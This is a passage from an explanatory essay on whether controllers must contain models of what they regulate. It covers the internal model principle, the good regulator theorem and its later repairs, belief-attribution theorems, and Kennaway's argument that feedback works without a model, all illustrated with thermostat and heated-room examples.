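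The camera receives e all the time, including when the screen is right, so in ordinary language it doesn't use error feedback. But Wonham's formal condition is weaker than his description of it, and the camera satisfies it because a device without memory has only one state, which trivially determines the next one. The camera instead fails the detectability condition, because three different shifts all correspond to the same unchanging controller state. Taking the observable factor of the environment wouldn't help much. It would merge the three shifts into a single state that never changes, and the theorem would then correctly imply that the camera contains a model of that state.

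A device with a little memory is a harder case. Suppose a sign reads e from the office at each change of shift, adds 1 and shows the result. Its rule is c → e + 1, which is the same function as c + 1 + (e − c). The nine total states follow one another as before, so all four formal conditions hold, and the theorem implies that this sign has an internal model too. But it can't keep time on its own, because it needs to read e at every step. Wonham's mathematics can't distinguish the two signs, because a rule for total states doesn't specify which signals pass along which wires. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* raises the related objection that the theorem establishes a correlation between controller and environment, but a model should also have a causal link to what it models.

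### From robustness to feedback

Wonham's second assertion could remove some of this trouble, because it derives error feedback from robustness. The heated room shows how that might work. At 0 °C outside, the room needs 4 units of power. A house that leaks heat twice as fast needs 4 units at 10 °C outside. If a controller's only state is its power output and it regulates both houses perfectly, that state must stay at 4 in either house, so its next state can't depend on whether the outdoor temperature is 0 °C or 10 °C. For every outdoor temperature below 20 °C, there is a leak rate at which the house needs 4 units. So when the room is on target, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.

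In the general version, the environment, the controller and the plant each have parameters, and internal stability, perfect regulation and detectability must hold for all their values. Wonham writes the controller's next state as a function of the present states of the environment, the plant and the controller. He then assumes that changes in the parameters can take the environment and the plant through all their states while the controller's state stays the same, which he calls "Rich Parameter Perturbation". The controller's next state is the same throughout, so it depends only on the controller's present state. The rest of the argument goes as before.

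These changes only move the environment to a different trajectory under the same rule, as a change in the weather from a steady 0 °C to a steady 10 °C would. Like the general proof, the linear theorem guarantees nothing if the generator of the disturbance changes. Wonham uses this point to suggest that the river pilot's "shape of the river" might be any typical trajectory.

The assumption is demanding, and read literally it excludes the heated room. The room's only state is its temperature, which on target is 20 °C whatever the leak, so changing the walls cannot take it through all its possible values. A milder reading, in which the changes need only cover states that can occur on target, includes the room and is enough for the argument above. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* notes that Wonham implies the linear theorem is a special case of the abstract one, but adds that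 its author has not verified this. For robust regulation, the linear proof is still the firmer of the two.

### The 2025 restatement

Baltieri and colleagues reformulated the theorem to include the connections between the environment, the plant and the controller. They describe a system by its states, its inputs and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and input. The environment has no inputs, the plant receives the states of the environment and the controller, and the controller receives only the state of the plant.

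They define a *model* as a structure-preserving surjection from the states of the modelled system to the states of the model. "Surjection" means that every state of the model stands for at least one state of the system, and "structure-preserving" means that stepping and then looking gives the same result as looking and then stepping, as it did for the sign. Inputs have to map in the same way, so a system with no inputs can only have models with no inputs. The environment, plant and controller taken together have no inputs, so a controller that models all of this must be autonomous too. They use this to explain why the theorem needs something like error feedback.

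The definition allows trivial models. If we treat two houses in different towns as one system, either house counts as a model of the pair, because the map that drops the other house is a structure-preserving surjection. Such a model is called trivial because the two houses don't affect each other and the temperature in one gives no information about the other.

Their first theorem assumes the wiring just described, that the system eventually enters the target and stays there, and that the controller is autonomous from then on. Autonomous means that the controller's next state is the same for every input from the plant that can occur on the attractor. This version of the theorem distinguishes the two signs if the plant is taken to be whatever passes the signal to the sign. The error-driven sign meets the third assumption because it receives only zeros on the attractor, but the other sign fails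 it because it receives 0, 1 and 2 in turn and responds differently to each.

According to the theorem, the controller models the entire closed system, including the environment, the plant and the controller itself. The proof is to forget everything except the controller's state and check that the definition of a model holds. The modelling map is part of a description of the system that a designer or theorist might give, and the authors contrast it with an "internal model", meaning a mechanism inside the controller. In their view, it indicates that somebody must have designed the controller to somehow predict how the whole system works. They also show that any model of this kind can be interpreted in terms of beliefs.

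Getting from the whole system to the environment requires a fourth assumption, that each state of the environment on the attractor corresponds to exactly one total state. Wonham's version makes this part of internal stability. Baltieri and colleagues call it "arguably the core" of the theorem as Hepburn and Wonham present it, but find it hard to motivate in practice. They therefore regard their first theorem, which doesn't need it, as the stronger result.

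It is easy to build a good regulator that breaks the fourth assumption. For example, the room could have two heaters, each with its own integrator fed by the same error. When it is 0 °C outside, the two totals have to add up to 4. The error always changes both by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes, and they could settle at 2 and 2 or at 1 and 3, depending on where they started. The room settles at exactly 20 °C in either case. But the weather no longer determines the controller's state, so there is no map from the weather to that state, and the controller is not a model of the weather under the 2025 definition. If the house's leak is known, the outdoor temperature can be calculated from the sum of the totals, so there is a map in the opposite direction and the weather counts as a model of the controller.

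The assumption is easier to defend than Baltieri and colleagues allow. Any linear loop in which the effects of the starting state die out meets it, because only the response to the environment remains. Engineers usually demand this anyway, and many would call the two integrators a design fault, since one heater could end up supplying all the heat. The assumption is harder to defend for systems that are supposed to have memory. Two animals in the same surroundings can both regulate their temperature well while their brains are in different states, because they have different pasts.

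### Noise and margins

Baltieri and colleagues also call the autonomy assumption quite strong and say that many control strategies violate it. Their example is a controller that uses error feedback to keep a system within some margin of a reference value despite noise. The controller has to keep reacting to the noise, so it isn't autonomous even while it is succeeding.

For this reason, the theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary on-off thermostat, even without noise. If the target is a band from 19 °C to 21 °C, the thermostat keeps the room on target all day. But the switch flips in response to the thermometer reading, so the controller's next state depends on the room as well as on the switch's present position. We therefore can't use the theorem to confirm or rule out a model in the thermostat.

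Randomness in the environment causes a different problem. Suppose that one time in ten, at random, the shift on duty stays for another turn. The error-driven sign has already moved on, so it is wrong until it corrects itself at the next change. It is right nine times out of ten, but no autonomous sign could achieve perfect regulation here. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* makes the general point that a deterministic, autonomous controller can't stay in one-to-one correspondence with an environment that contains randomness.

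The essay also points out that in many real control systems the error becomes small but never exactly zero, an idealisation reached only as time goes to infinity. Even in the equations for the heated room, with the controller u = 2e + ∫e, the error after a day is less than a hundred-thousandth of a degree but never settles at zero in any finite time. Wonham's finite proof requires the system to reach zero error after some number of steps. Hepburn and Wonham's version for smooth systems requires perfect tracking only in the limit, so it covers the room's slow approach to zero. It doesn't cover irregular gusts through a badly fitted door, because each one pushes the error away from zero again. One could treat small errors as zero and near-autonomy as autonomy, but the essay's author doubts that this would work for every system, since small discrepancies may grow in a chaotic one.

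### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

The proof of the first assertion is so short that a reader may suspect its assumptions already include the model, and this is partly right. We saw that error feedback and detectability make the map from the attractor to the controller one-to-one. Conversely, if each controller state occurs with only one total state, the controller's state determines what the whole system, including the controller, does next, so the error-feedback condition holds on the attractor. Different total states also have different controller states, so detectability holds. On the attractor, then, the two conditions together are equivalent to the faithful copy. The same objection applies to the first theorem of the 2025 restatement, since its controller counts as a model whenever it is autonomous.

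The reply is that the conditions describe real regulators, and that an engineer can check the main ones without looking for a model. Imagine a sealed box on the wall that controls a heater and receives only the difference between 20 °C and the room's temperature. In any steady weather, the room settles at 20 °C. From the wiring and the thermometer, we can infer that the box contains something that can hold any of a range of values indefinitely. We can also establish detectability without opening the box. Different weather requires different heater power, and when the temperature difference is zero, the box can only put out different power if its state is different. This short argument gives us real information about the inside of the box.

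The reply works for the integral controller and for similar designs in which the wiring is known. It is much weaker when applying the conditions requires someone to choose, after the fact, what counts as the system's states, target and environment. Thobani's objection that the theorem's notion of a model is too permissive relies on this freedom. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* accepts the proof and grants that the linear version seems to describe useful regulators, but doubts that the conditions apply to agents in general.

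The second assertion would be a better answer to the charge, because it starts from robust performance and derives the feedback structure. For linear systems, Francis and Wonham's theorem does this using small changes in the parameters. In the general setting, the derivation depends on a condition called Rich Parameter Perturbation, which is harder to check than a controller's wiring. The abstract theorem extends the principle to many more kinds of equations than the linear theorem does, but it still requires perfect regulation. For most systems outside engineering, someone has to argue separately that its conditions hold.

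## The view that every regulator can be read as having beliefs

The internal model principle doesn't cover an on-off thermostat, because its switch keeps responding to the room even while the room is on target. An older claim, which later writers call the good regulator theorem, allows no such exceptions. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to change model-making "from optional to compulsory". An air traffic control designer could then start by modelling the airport without worrying that the work might be useless, and neurologists would know what to look for in the brain. According to *good regulator theorem* (2021), a note on the theorem's relevance to AI, people usually take it as a strong argument that AI needs model-based techniques.

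The proof establishes much less than the title claims. Two later theorems come closer to establishing that claim. One adds conditions under which a regulator has to store a model, and the other lets an observer supply the model.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Their setting has three variables. S is the state of the system, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, which S and R determine together. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits.

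The heated room fits this setting if the controller makes one choice a day. S is the outdoor temperature, which is 0 °C, 10 °C or 20 °C with equal probability. R is the heater's power, and Z is the temperature the room settles at.

| Heater power | 0 °C outside | 10 °C outside | 20 °C outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 0 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C |
| 2 units | 10 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C |
| 4 units | 20 °C | 30 °C | 40 °C |
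| 6 units | 30 °C | 40 °C | 50 °C |

Conant and Ashby first describe a good regulator as one that keeps Z within a set of good outcomes. For the proof they switch to another standard, under which regulation succeeds if the *entropy* of Z is as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes are spread, and it is zero when the same outcome occurs every time. One reason given for choosing entropy is that it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

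Suppose the controller supplies 2 units on a 10 °C day, none on a 20 °C day, and either 4 units or 2, with equal probability, on a 0 °C day. The room settles at 20 °C five times out of six and at 10 °C once in six, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.65 bits. If the controller always supplies 4 units on the 0 °C day, the entropy falls to zero.

The main step of the proof generalises this. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state of the system, shifting some probability from the outcome that is rarer overall to the more common one always lowers the entropy of the outcomes. A regulator that minimises this entropy therefore produces only one outcome for each state of the system.

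The controller may still have several ways of producing that outcome. If the room has two identical heaters, it can choose at random which one supplies the 4 units. Conant and Ashby call this randomness unnecessary complexity. Removing it leaves one action for each state of the system, so R is a deterministic function of S.

The theorem proves no more than that. Reinforcement learning researchers would call such a function a policy. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

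### What the proof leaves out

Conant and Ashby acknowledge in their comments on the proof that the theorem doesn't apply to every good regulator. For example, it doesn't apply to the controller that chooses between two heaters by tossing a coin, even though that controller regulates as well as any other. They dismiss such regulators as needlessly complex, but Thobani points out that a regulator without noise isn't obviously simpler to design, since eliminating the noise may take extra work.

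The function from S to R need not carry any information about S either. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes in the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and its constant angle counts as a function of the hole's location. Nobody would say that the putter models that location. Conant and Ashby saw a danger of this kind. They conceded that one could define "isomorphism" in so many ways that almost any claim could be made true by adjusting the definition, but they believed their own definition picked out a case worth stating.

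Low entropy is also different from success. A controller that supplies 6, 4 and 2 units on the three kinds of day keeps the room at 30 °C every time, and by this standard it does as well as one that keeps the room at 20 °C. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) repeats an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a long primer on the theorem, in which a thermostat reliably heats a room to 350 °F (about 177 °C). One of Thobani's reviewers suggested a defence: perhaps Conant and Ashby thought that the hard part was to confine the outcome to a narrow range, and that where the range lay was a matter of choice. This works for the heater, where two units more or less on every kind of day move the room's temperature by 10 °C. It doesn't work in general, because a taxi driver could make the outcome of every booking perfectly predictable by leaving the car in the garage,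 but that wouldn't help the driver get passengers to their destinations.

The theorem also has little to do with the controllers in the internal model principle. Conant and Ashby regarded control by error as primitive, because the error has to occur before the regulator can react to it. A centre in a cow's brain responds to a fall in blood temperature, but ordinarily the skin senses the cold air first and the body produces more heat before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby preferred this second kind, feedforward regulation. They say their theorem covers both kinds, but in the proof the regulator R responds to the system S and never to the outcome Z.

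A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) objects that such a regulator is working in the dark, and that the theorem doesn't cover real room thermostats or the rest of control theory. The essay's author replies that the setting is a toy model. It can represent a single decision made with the system's state fully visible, or the same decision made anew each day, but not a running total of past errors. Writers often cite the two theorems together, though neither theorem's proof helps prove the other.

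The last gap matters most for the question of what a controller contains. As the same essay stresses, the theorem is about behaviour. It relates the regulator's output to its input, and any internal structure that produces this relation is consistent with the theorem.

### When a regulator has to store a model

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) looks for conditions that do constrain a regulator's internal structure. He calls Conant and Ashby's notion of a model "rather silly" because their regulator receives the system's state, S, directly as input. A device that merely passed on its input would count as a model of the system, however complex the system was.

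His first change is to let the regulator see only some evidence, X, about the system's state. He also replaces low entropy with high expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The evidence determines a *posterior distribution*, the probability of each state of the system given that evidence. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior, the regulator faces the same decision problem, so the best action depends only on the posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved the corresponding result for entropy, where the argument is harder because the best response to one piece of evidence depends on the responses to all the others.

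This result is still about behaviour. A printed table listing the best action for every possible piece of evidence would satisfy it, even though the table calculates no probabilities. Wentworth's second change addresses this by separating the evidence from the decision, so the regulator has to store something in between.

Suppose a caretaker reads the barometer in the evening and leaves a note for a colleague who starts at midnight and can't see that reading. During the night the colleague receives one request that the caretaker could not foresee, such as to salt the steps or cover the tomatoes. The right response depends on whether there will be a frost. What must the note contain?

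Wentworth gives four conditions under which it must contain the posterior distribution:

- The regulator, here the caretaker and the colleague together, makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two rounds, and the regulator has to keep the first round until it makes its decision.
- The regulator stores as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- The second round can pose many different tasks. For any two different posteriors, at least one possible task has a different best response under each.

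If two barometer readings imply the same chance of frost, each request has the same best response under both, so the shortest sufficient note is also the same. If they imply different chances, some request has different best responses, so the notes must differ. This proves that the notes correspond one to one with the posteriors. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one optimal way to respond, and sketches how to drop this assumption.

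The argument depends mostly on the fourth condition. Suppose that salting the steps is worthwhile if the chance of frost is above 50%, and covering the tomatoes is worthwhile if it is above 10%. If those are the only two requests, the note only needs to record whether the chance is below 10%, between 10% and 50%, or above 50%. The caretaker has to distinguish a 30% chance from a 40% chance only if some request has a threshold between them. The proof in *General agents contain world models* also relies on an agent facing many possible tasks.

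Wentworth's argument is sound, and unlike Conant and Ashby's, it reaches a conclusion about what is inside the regulator. But it requires exact optimality and the smallest possible memory. A caretaker with a large enough sheet of paper could copy out the barometer reading, and one who accepted a few bad decisions could round the chance of frost to the nearest ten per cent. The theorem also doesn't specify how the posterior is encoded, since any set of notes works if each posterior has a different note. The stored posterior describes the state of the system, which need not include how that state changes. It is a forecast only if S covers the future, as it does in the frost example.

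A thermostat doesn't meet the conditions of Wentworth's theorem. It has the same task every day, so it never receives later information that determines which of many tasks it faces. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a thermostat to store a posterior.

### Beliefs assigned from outside

Virgo and colleagues presented a different repair at an artificial life conference in October 2025. They wanted a theorem that covers every good regulator, including the simple robots and simulated animals that artificial life researchers have built with no apparent model inside. They therefore used the observer's sense of "model", in which a device has a model if someone can consistently describe it as having beliefs.

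Their agent has internal states x. In state x it takes the action r(x), then receives a sensor reading s and moves to the state u(x, s). Everything outside the agent is its environment, which for a thermostat means the room as well as the weather. When the environment is in state y and the agent takes action a, the environment moves to a new state y′ and produces a reading s. Both are given by a function e:

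(y′, s) = e(y, a)

An observer chooses a *good set* G, the set of combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. G can restrict the environment, as when a room has to stay between 19 °C and 25 °C, or the agent, as when an animal has to keep its body warm.

The agent is a good regulator if there is a nonempty *regulating set* R of such combinations that lies entirely within G and is *forward-closed*, meaning that once the combined system is in R, it stays there. The system doesn't have to reach R from a state outside it, so this standard is weaker than the one in the internal model principle.

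Virgo and colleagues turn R into beliefs with one definition:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

When the agent is in state x, the observer describes it as believing that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). Similarly, φ(x), the set of all y for which (x, y) is in G, contains the environment states that the agent "wants" when it is in state x.

The beliefs also have to be consistent, so each new belief must include every environment state that a careful reasoner could not rule out:

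{y′ : (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)) for some y in ψ(x)} ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

The sign ⊆ means "is contained in", so the new belief may also include other states.

By the theorem, the agent is a good regulator, with good set G and regulating set R, exactly when the beliefs meet three conditions. They must be consistent in the sense just given, they must always lie within what the agent wants, and they must be non-empty in at least one agent state. An empty belief rules out every state of the environment.

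The proof matches these with the three properties of R. R contains at least one combination exactly when ψ(x) is non-empty for some x. R lies within G exactly when ψ(x) lies within φ(x) for every x. The remaining pair is forward closure and consistency. Running the system for one step from any combination (x, y) in R leads to (u(x, s), y′). Forward closure requires this new combination to be in R, which by the definition of ψ means that y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). Consistency is the same requirement, applied to every combination in R.

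The result requires no assumptions about feedback, perfect regulation or detectability, but the beliefs contain no information beyond G and R. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the two maps are the regulating set and the good set "in disguise".

### What the thermostat believes

The on-off thermostat from the first section is an example. Its heater supplies 6 units, turns on below 19.5 °C and turns off above 20.5 °C. Suppose the thermostat checks the room every six minutes, and its sensor reports only "too cold", "too warm" or "in between". The outdoor temperature is steady at a value between 0 °C and 10 °C, and the room has to stay between 19 °C and 25 °C.

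One regulating set gives the thermostat these beliefs. When the heater is on, it believes that the room is between 19.3 °C and 20.5 °C. When the heater is off, it believes that the room is between 19.5 °C and 20.7 °C. In both cases it believes that the outdoor temperature is between 0 °C and 10 °C.

To check consistency, suppose the heater is off, the room is at 19.5 °C and it is 0 °C outside. In six minutes the room cools to 19.3 °C, the sensor reads "too cold" and the heater comes on. The actual temperature is within the range the thermostat is now said to believe. If instead the heater is on, the room is at 20.5 °C and it is 10 °C outside, the room warms to 20.7 °C and the heater goes off. The temperature is again within the new believed range. All these temperatures are also within the wanted range, so the observer can say that the thermostat always believes its goal is satisfied and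 is always right.

The thermostat also loses information, because its only memory is the position of the switch. A careful reasoner who read "too cold" just after the heater had been off would know that the room was between 19.3 °C and 19.5 °C, but the belief assigned to the thermostat extends up to 20.5 °C.

These beliefs contain little information. The two ranges for the room's temperature overlap almost entirely, and the belief about the weather never changes. Under this reading, the thermostat has a crude model of the room's current temperature and only a fixed assumption about the weather.

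### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop, whose job is to hold a door open, is an extreme case because it has only one state. The theorem still applies, so an observer can assign it a belief, but only one, which never changes. In effect, the belief is that the world is in R, and that if it is in R now, it will still be in R at the next step. Although R may be very complicated, Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial because none of the complication depends on the doorstop's state, and they see little reason to take it seriously.

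Their opposite example is a detective who searches for clues, questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. Her internal state changes with what she finds, and her next action depends on that state. The beliefs the theorem assigns to her would reflect what she knows about the case. Virgo and colleagues describe her as highly "intertwined" with her surroundings and expect many systems of interest to fall between her and the doorstop.

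They reconcile their theorem with the robots that seem to have no model by arguing that every good regulator has one, but that in some cases it is trivial. A theorem about every good regulator must cover doorstops too, and they would rather grant the doorstop a trivial model than add assumptions that exclude it. For the same reason, they reject the advice Conant and Ashby drew from their own theorem, that a designer should always start by building a model. A carpenter, for example, can cut a wedge to hold a door open without first building a model of the door.

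Because G may concern only the agent's own state, an animal that keeps its temperature within bounds also counts as a good regulator under the theorem, and the beliefs assigned to it are about its environment. Virgo and colleagues conclude, as an informal corollary, that whatever regulates itself well must have a model of its surroundings. The corollary is weaker than Conant and Ashby's similar claim about the brain because it doesn't exclude trivial models.

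### From copied dynamics to beliefs

The same four researchers had earlier connected the belief reading to the internal model principle, in which a model is a map from system states to controller states. Baltieri and colleagues invert this map. For each controller state, they collect all the system states that map to it and treat that set as a belief.

In the heated room with integral control, the total settles at 4 units when it is 0 °C outside and the walls leak heat at the normal rate, or when it is 10 °C outside and they leak twice as fast. Someone who could read only the total could not rule out either case, or any other combination of leak rate and outdoor temperature that produces the same total. The controller's belief when its total is 4 is this set of possible combinations.

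Baltieri and colleagues prove that beliefs obtained in this way always form a *possibilistic Bayesian filter*. A Bayesian filter tracks a hidden state that changes over time. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible states, predicts how that distribution will change, and corrects the prediction with each observation. A possibilistic filter does the same with a set of possible states instead of a probability distribution.

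The filter that comes out of the internal model principle is peculiar because it does not use its observations. The factory sign shows why this can still be consistent. When the sign shows 1, either the red crew or the blue crew may be working shift 1. In reality the crews alternate daily, so seeing the red crew would help to predict who works the next shift. But in the model that Baltieri and colleagues attribute to the sign, either crew may turn up at any change of shift. Seeing the current crew does not help to predict the next one in that model, so the sign can move from "shift 1, either crew" to "shift 2, either crew" without using an observation.

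These beliefs are also always disjoint, meaning that no state of the system fits two controller states. By contrast, the on-off thermostat's beliefs overlap between 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C, and its next belief depends on the sensor reading. So every controller with copied dynamics can be described as having beliefs, but so can many controllers without them. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the internal model principle's notion of a model is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view.

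### How much is up to the observer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. Virgo and colleagues place their theorem in a line of research that tries to make this idea mathematical. In their view, nobody has to describe a thermostat in terms of beliefs, but doing so isn't arbitrary, because the patterns in its behaviour that make the description possible are real.

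They list three choices the observer must make: where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it, which is the choice of R. All three affect the beliefs attributed to the thermostat. If the observer counts the sensor's latest report as part of the thermostat's state, the thermostat's beliefs about the room become sharper. If she chooses a regulating set in which the outdoor temperature is exactly 0 °C, the thermostat counts as certain that it is 0 °C outside. Another observer can choose a set that makes the same thermostat count as certain that it is 10 °C outside. The largest regulating set includes every steady outdoor temperature from −11 °C, below which the heater is too weak, to 25 °C, above which the room overheats even with the heater off. Virgo and colleagues hold that asking which of these readings is correct makes no sense unless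 the question is about something external, such as what the designer intended.

Other readings fail. An observer might say that the thermostat believes it is 0 °C outside when the heater is on and 10 °C when it is off. When the room gets warm and the heater goes off, this reading changes the thermostat's belief from 0 °C to 10 °C, but a careful reasoner who started from 0 °C would still conclude that it was 0 °C. An observer also cannot interpret this thermostat as keeping the room between 19.9 °C and 20.1 °C when the outside temperature is between 0 °C and 10 °C. The room's temperature keeps swinging beyond those limits, so no regulating set exists. These failures are facts about the thermostat and the room, which the observer's choices cannot change.

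The claim is weaker when the beliefs are about an environment other than the real one. Virgo and colleagues allow this on purpose, because an agent may be away from its natural surroundings or wrong about them. Suppose someone unplugs the heater on a freezing night. The switch stays on, the sensor keeps reading "too cold", and the room cools towards 0 °C. An observer can go on assigning the old beliefs, in which the heater works and the room is between 19.3 °C and 20.5 °C. Consistency restricts only how beliefs may change, so these beliefs can be consistent even though they are false. They stay consistent all night because a single "too cold" reading is always possible in the imagined room and the thermostat doesn't store how many it has had.

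Once an observer has chosen a boundary, a goal and an environment, the device's dynamics determine which beliefs she may assign to it. She can make those choices so freely that even a doorstop qualifies as having a model, so saying only that a device has a model conveys almost nothing. The useful information is how much the beliefs vary with the device's state, and Virgo and colleagues have not yet defined a measure of this.

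They do suggest ways to reduce the observer's role. One could study every possible boundary and goal at once, or score the choices and prefer those that score best. A third approach comes from biology, where some researchers hold that an organism's most basic goal is to keep existing. The good set would then be the states in which the organism still exists. This might fix a cow's goal without an observer, but it would not fix a thermostat's, because a thermostat goes on existing in a cold room and its target of 20 °C comes from the people who live there.

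## The view that feedback works without a model

If you opened a thermostat, you would find no part that holds beliefs about the room, though an observer could describe it as having them. People who think that feedback needs no model argue from what is inside the controller, as Richard Kennaway did for room thermostats and cruise controls in *Without models* (2009). The philosopher Tim van Gelder had made a similar argument in 1995 about James Watt's steam engine governor, hoping to show that minds might also work without representing anything. Their examples are good, but how far they support the view depends on how exact the control has to be.

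### Kennaway's argument from the parts

According to Kennaway, a controller does not need to have a model of the process it controls, use a model to work out what each action would do, or measure or predict disturbances. He agrees that some controllers do these things, but says that almost everyone who meets control systems for the first time wrongly assumes that all controllers must.

Kennaway uses "model" fairly strictly. A controller contains a model in his sense if someone designed some of its signals to relate to one another as the corresponding properties of the outside world do. Some industrial controllers clearly qualify, because they include a component that takes the same inputs as the plant and calculates nearly the same outputs. He counts a small-scale wing in a wind tunnel as a model for the same reason. He doesn't count a keycard as a model of the doors it opens, even though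 the card and the locks have to match.

In his notation, a proportional controller follows the rule

output = constant × (reference − perception)

The reference is the target and the perception is the measured value. In the heated room, u = 2e is this rule with a constant of 2. Kennaway goes through the terms and finds no model among them. The equation itself is a model of the controller, but it is held by the person who wrote it down. A cruise control that follows this rule senses only the car's speed, not the slope or the headwind. When passengers get in, it responds only to the change in speed that their weight causes.

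These devices also carry on unchanged when they fail. On a day hotter than the target, a thermostat with no cooling system keeps the heater off while the room gets warmer. In an exercise by Kennaway, a candle placed next to a thermostat warms it to 5 °C above the rest of the room. The thermostat then holds itself at the target temperature and the room 5 °C below it. Adding integral action wouldn't help, because the controller would receive an error of exactly zero while the room stayed 5 °C too cold.

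Kennaway's most elaborate example is a simulated robot with six legs and 44 proportional controllers, which walks over hilly ground towards particles of food. Nothing in its program represents the terrain ahead or the number of particles, though people who watch it tend to think that it planned a route around a hill or chose one particle over another. Kennaway notes that the robot does have a model of its own geometry. The robot's body is part of the plant, so even this example contains a partial model of the plant, though none of the environment.

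### Whose knowledge is it?

Many readers on LessWrong replied that a thermostat has an *implicit* model, because it turns the heater on when the room is cold and so must somehow contain the fact that heaters warm rooms. Kennaway answers that "implicit" in this context is "indistinguishable from 'not'". The designer has to know that heaters warm rooms and that this one is powerful enough for the room. That knowledge determines how the parts connect and what the constants are, but the finished controller doesn't contain it.

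The heated room example supports Kennaway's view. An engineer could have calculated the gain of 2 from the leak and the strength of the heater, or tried a few values until one worked. The controller would be the same either way, and nobody could work out the leak from the gain alone. Kennaway set his robot's gains by physical intuition and a little trial and error.

One commenter compared the thermostat to a person who repeats a decision they reasoned out earlier and still succeeds because of that reasoning. Kennaway replied that a designer's reasoning affects a finished device only through the parts the designer put in, so anyone who wants to know how the device works should look at those parts. He made the same point about evolution, arguing that knowing how it produced an animal does little to explain how the animal works. Kennaway did not disagree when the commenter restated the objection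 without the disputed words, saying only that some earlier process had matched the controller to its surroundings. Their disagreement was almost entirely about what explains the thermostat's success, rather than what the thermostat contains.

A stronger objection is that a thermostat's temperature reading is already a model, because it summarises the motion of many molecules in one number and the switch depends on that number. Several commenters held this view, and one said that any programmer would call such a value a model. Kennaway called these trivial models, in which one number stands for another, and said that they leave out what the controller does. He accepts that controllers have perceptions. The disagreement is therefore about whether a single number can be a model, which also matters for the running total in an integral controller.

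Kennaway also thinks people greatly overestimate how useful a model inside a controller would be. A thermostat that has turned on the heater is already warming the room as fast as it can, so he doubts a model would help. In a later exchange, a correspondent described a thermostat with a camera and a powerful computer, which has learned that cocktail glasses on the table mean a party. The guests will soon warm the room, and there is no cooling system. Suppose the penalty for a wrong temperature is the square of the deviation. If the thermostat does nothing in advance, the room is on target now and 10 °C too warm during the party, for a total penalty of 0 + 100 = 100. If it lets the room cool by 2 °C beforehand, the deviations are −2 °C and 8 °C, and the total is 4 + 64 = 68.

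Feedback alone can't produce this behaviour, because the controller would have to act while the error was still zero. The example therefore refutes the claim that a thermostat could never benefit from a model. It doesn't refute Kennaway's main claim, and the correspondent agreed with him that a model isn't essential.

Kennaway worried that controllers that learn a model as they run would, in practice, remove the variation they need to learn from. If a controller holds a room at 20 °C, for example, the temperature doesn't vary enough to show how the room responds to heat. Some adaptive controllers then go through a cycle that engineers call bursting. The model's estimates drift, with nothing to correct them, until control fails and the plant starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides new information, so the estimates improve and control returns until they drift again.

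### An on-off thermostat on cold and colder days

The common household thermostat is Kennaway's best case. A 6-unit heater can't raise the heated room to 20.5 °C when it is −10 °C outside, so suppose the owner has installed an 8-unit one. The thermostat turns it on when the room falls to 19.5 °C and off when the room reaches 20.5 °C.

At full power the heater warms the room by 4 °C an hour. When it is 0 °C outside, a room near 20 °C loses about 2 °C an hour through the walls, so the temperature rises by about 2 °C an hour with the heater on and falls at the same rate with it off. The room takes about 30 minutes to cross the one-degree gap in either direction. When it is −10 °C outside, the room warms by only 1 °C an hour with the heater on and cools by 3 °C an hour with it off.

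| Outdoor temperature | Heater on | Heater off | Share of time on | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 25% | 2 units |
| 0 °C | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 50% | 4 units |
| −10 °C | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 75% | 6 units |

The heater's average power matches what the room needs in each kind of weather. The share of time the heater is on, or its *duty cycle*, follows the outdoor temperature so closely that someone who timed the clicks could work out how cold it was outside. If correlation is enough for a model, something in this system models the weather.

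The duty cycle correlates with the weather, but it is hard to say that the thermostat contains this correlation, because no part of it stores the duty cycle. Its only memory is the state of a two-position switch. The timing depends on the room, because the switch changes only after the room has cooled or warmed by a degree. If the thermostat were kept on a bench at a steady 20 °C, its switch would stay in the same position whatever the weather. So the correlation belongs to the thermostat and the room together.

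The neighbour could also be wrong about the weather. If the walls leak heat 50% faster than they used to, the heater runs for 60 minutes and rests for 20 when it is 0 °C outside, just as it used to at −10 °C. The neighbour can tell from the clicks how much heat the room needs, but must also know how fast the walls leak heat to work out the outdoor temperature.

The internal model principle doesn't apply to the on-off thermostat because the error never settles at zero, so the thermostat's success is neither a counterexample to the theorem nor evidence for a model. The thermostat still keeps the room's average temperature over a full cycle within a hundredth of a degree of 20 °C in all three kinds of weather, without storing a running total. The proportional controller u = 2e leaves the room nearly 2 °C too cold on a freezing day.

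That lasts as long as the heater is powerful enough. At −30 °C outside, the heater would run continuously and the room would settle at 10 °C.

### Does Watt's governor represent the engine's speed?

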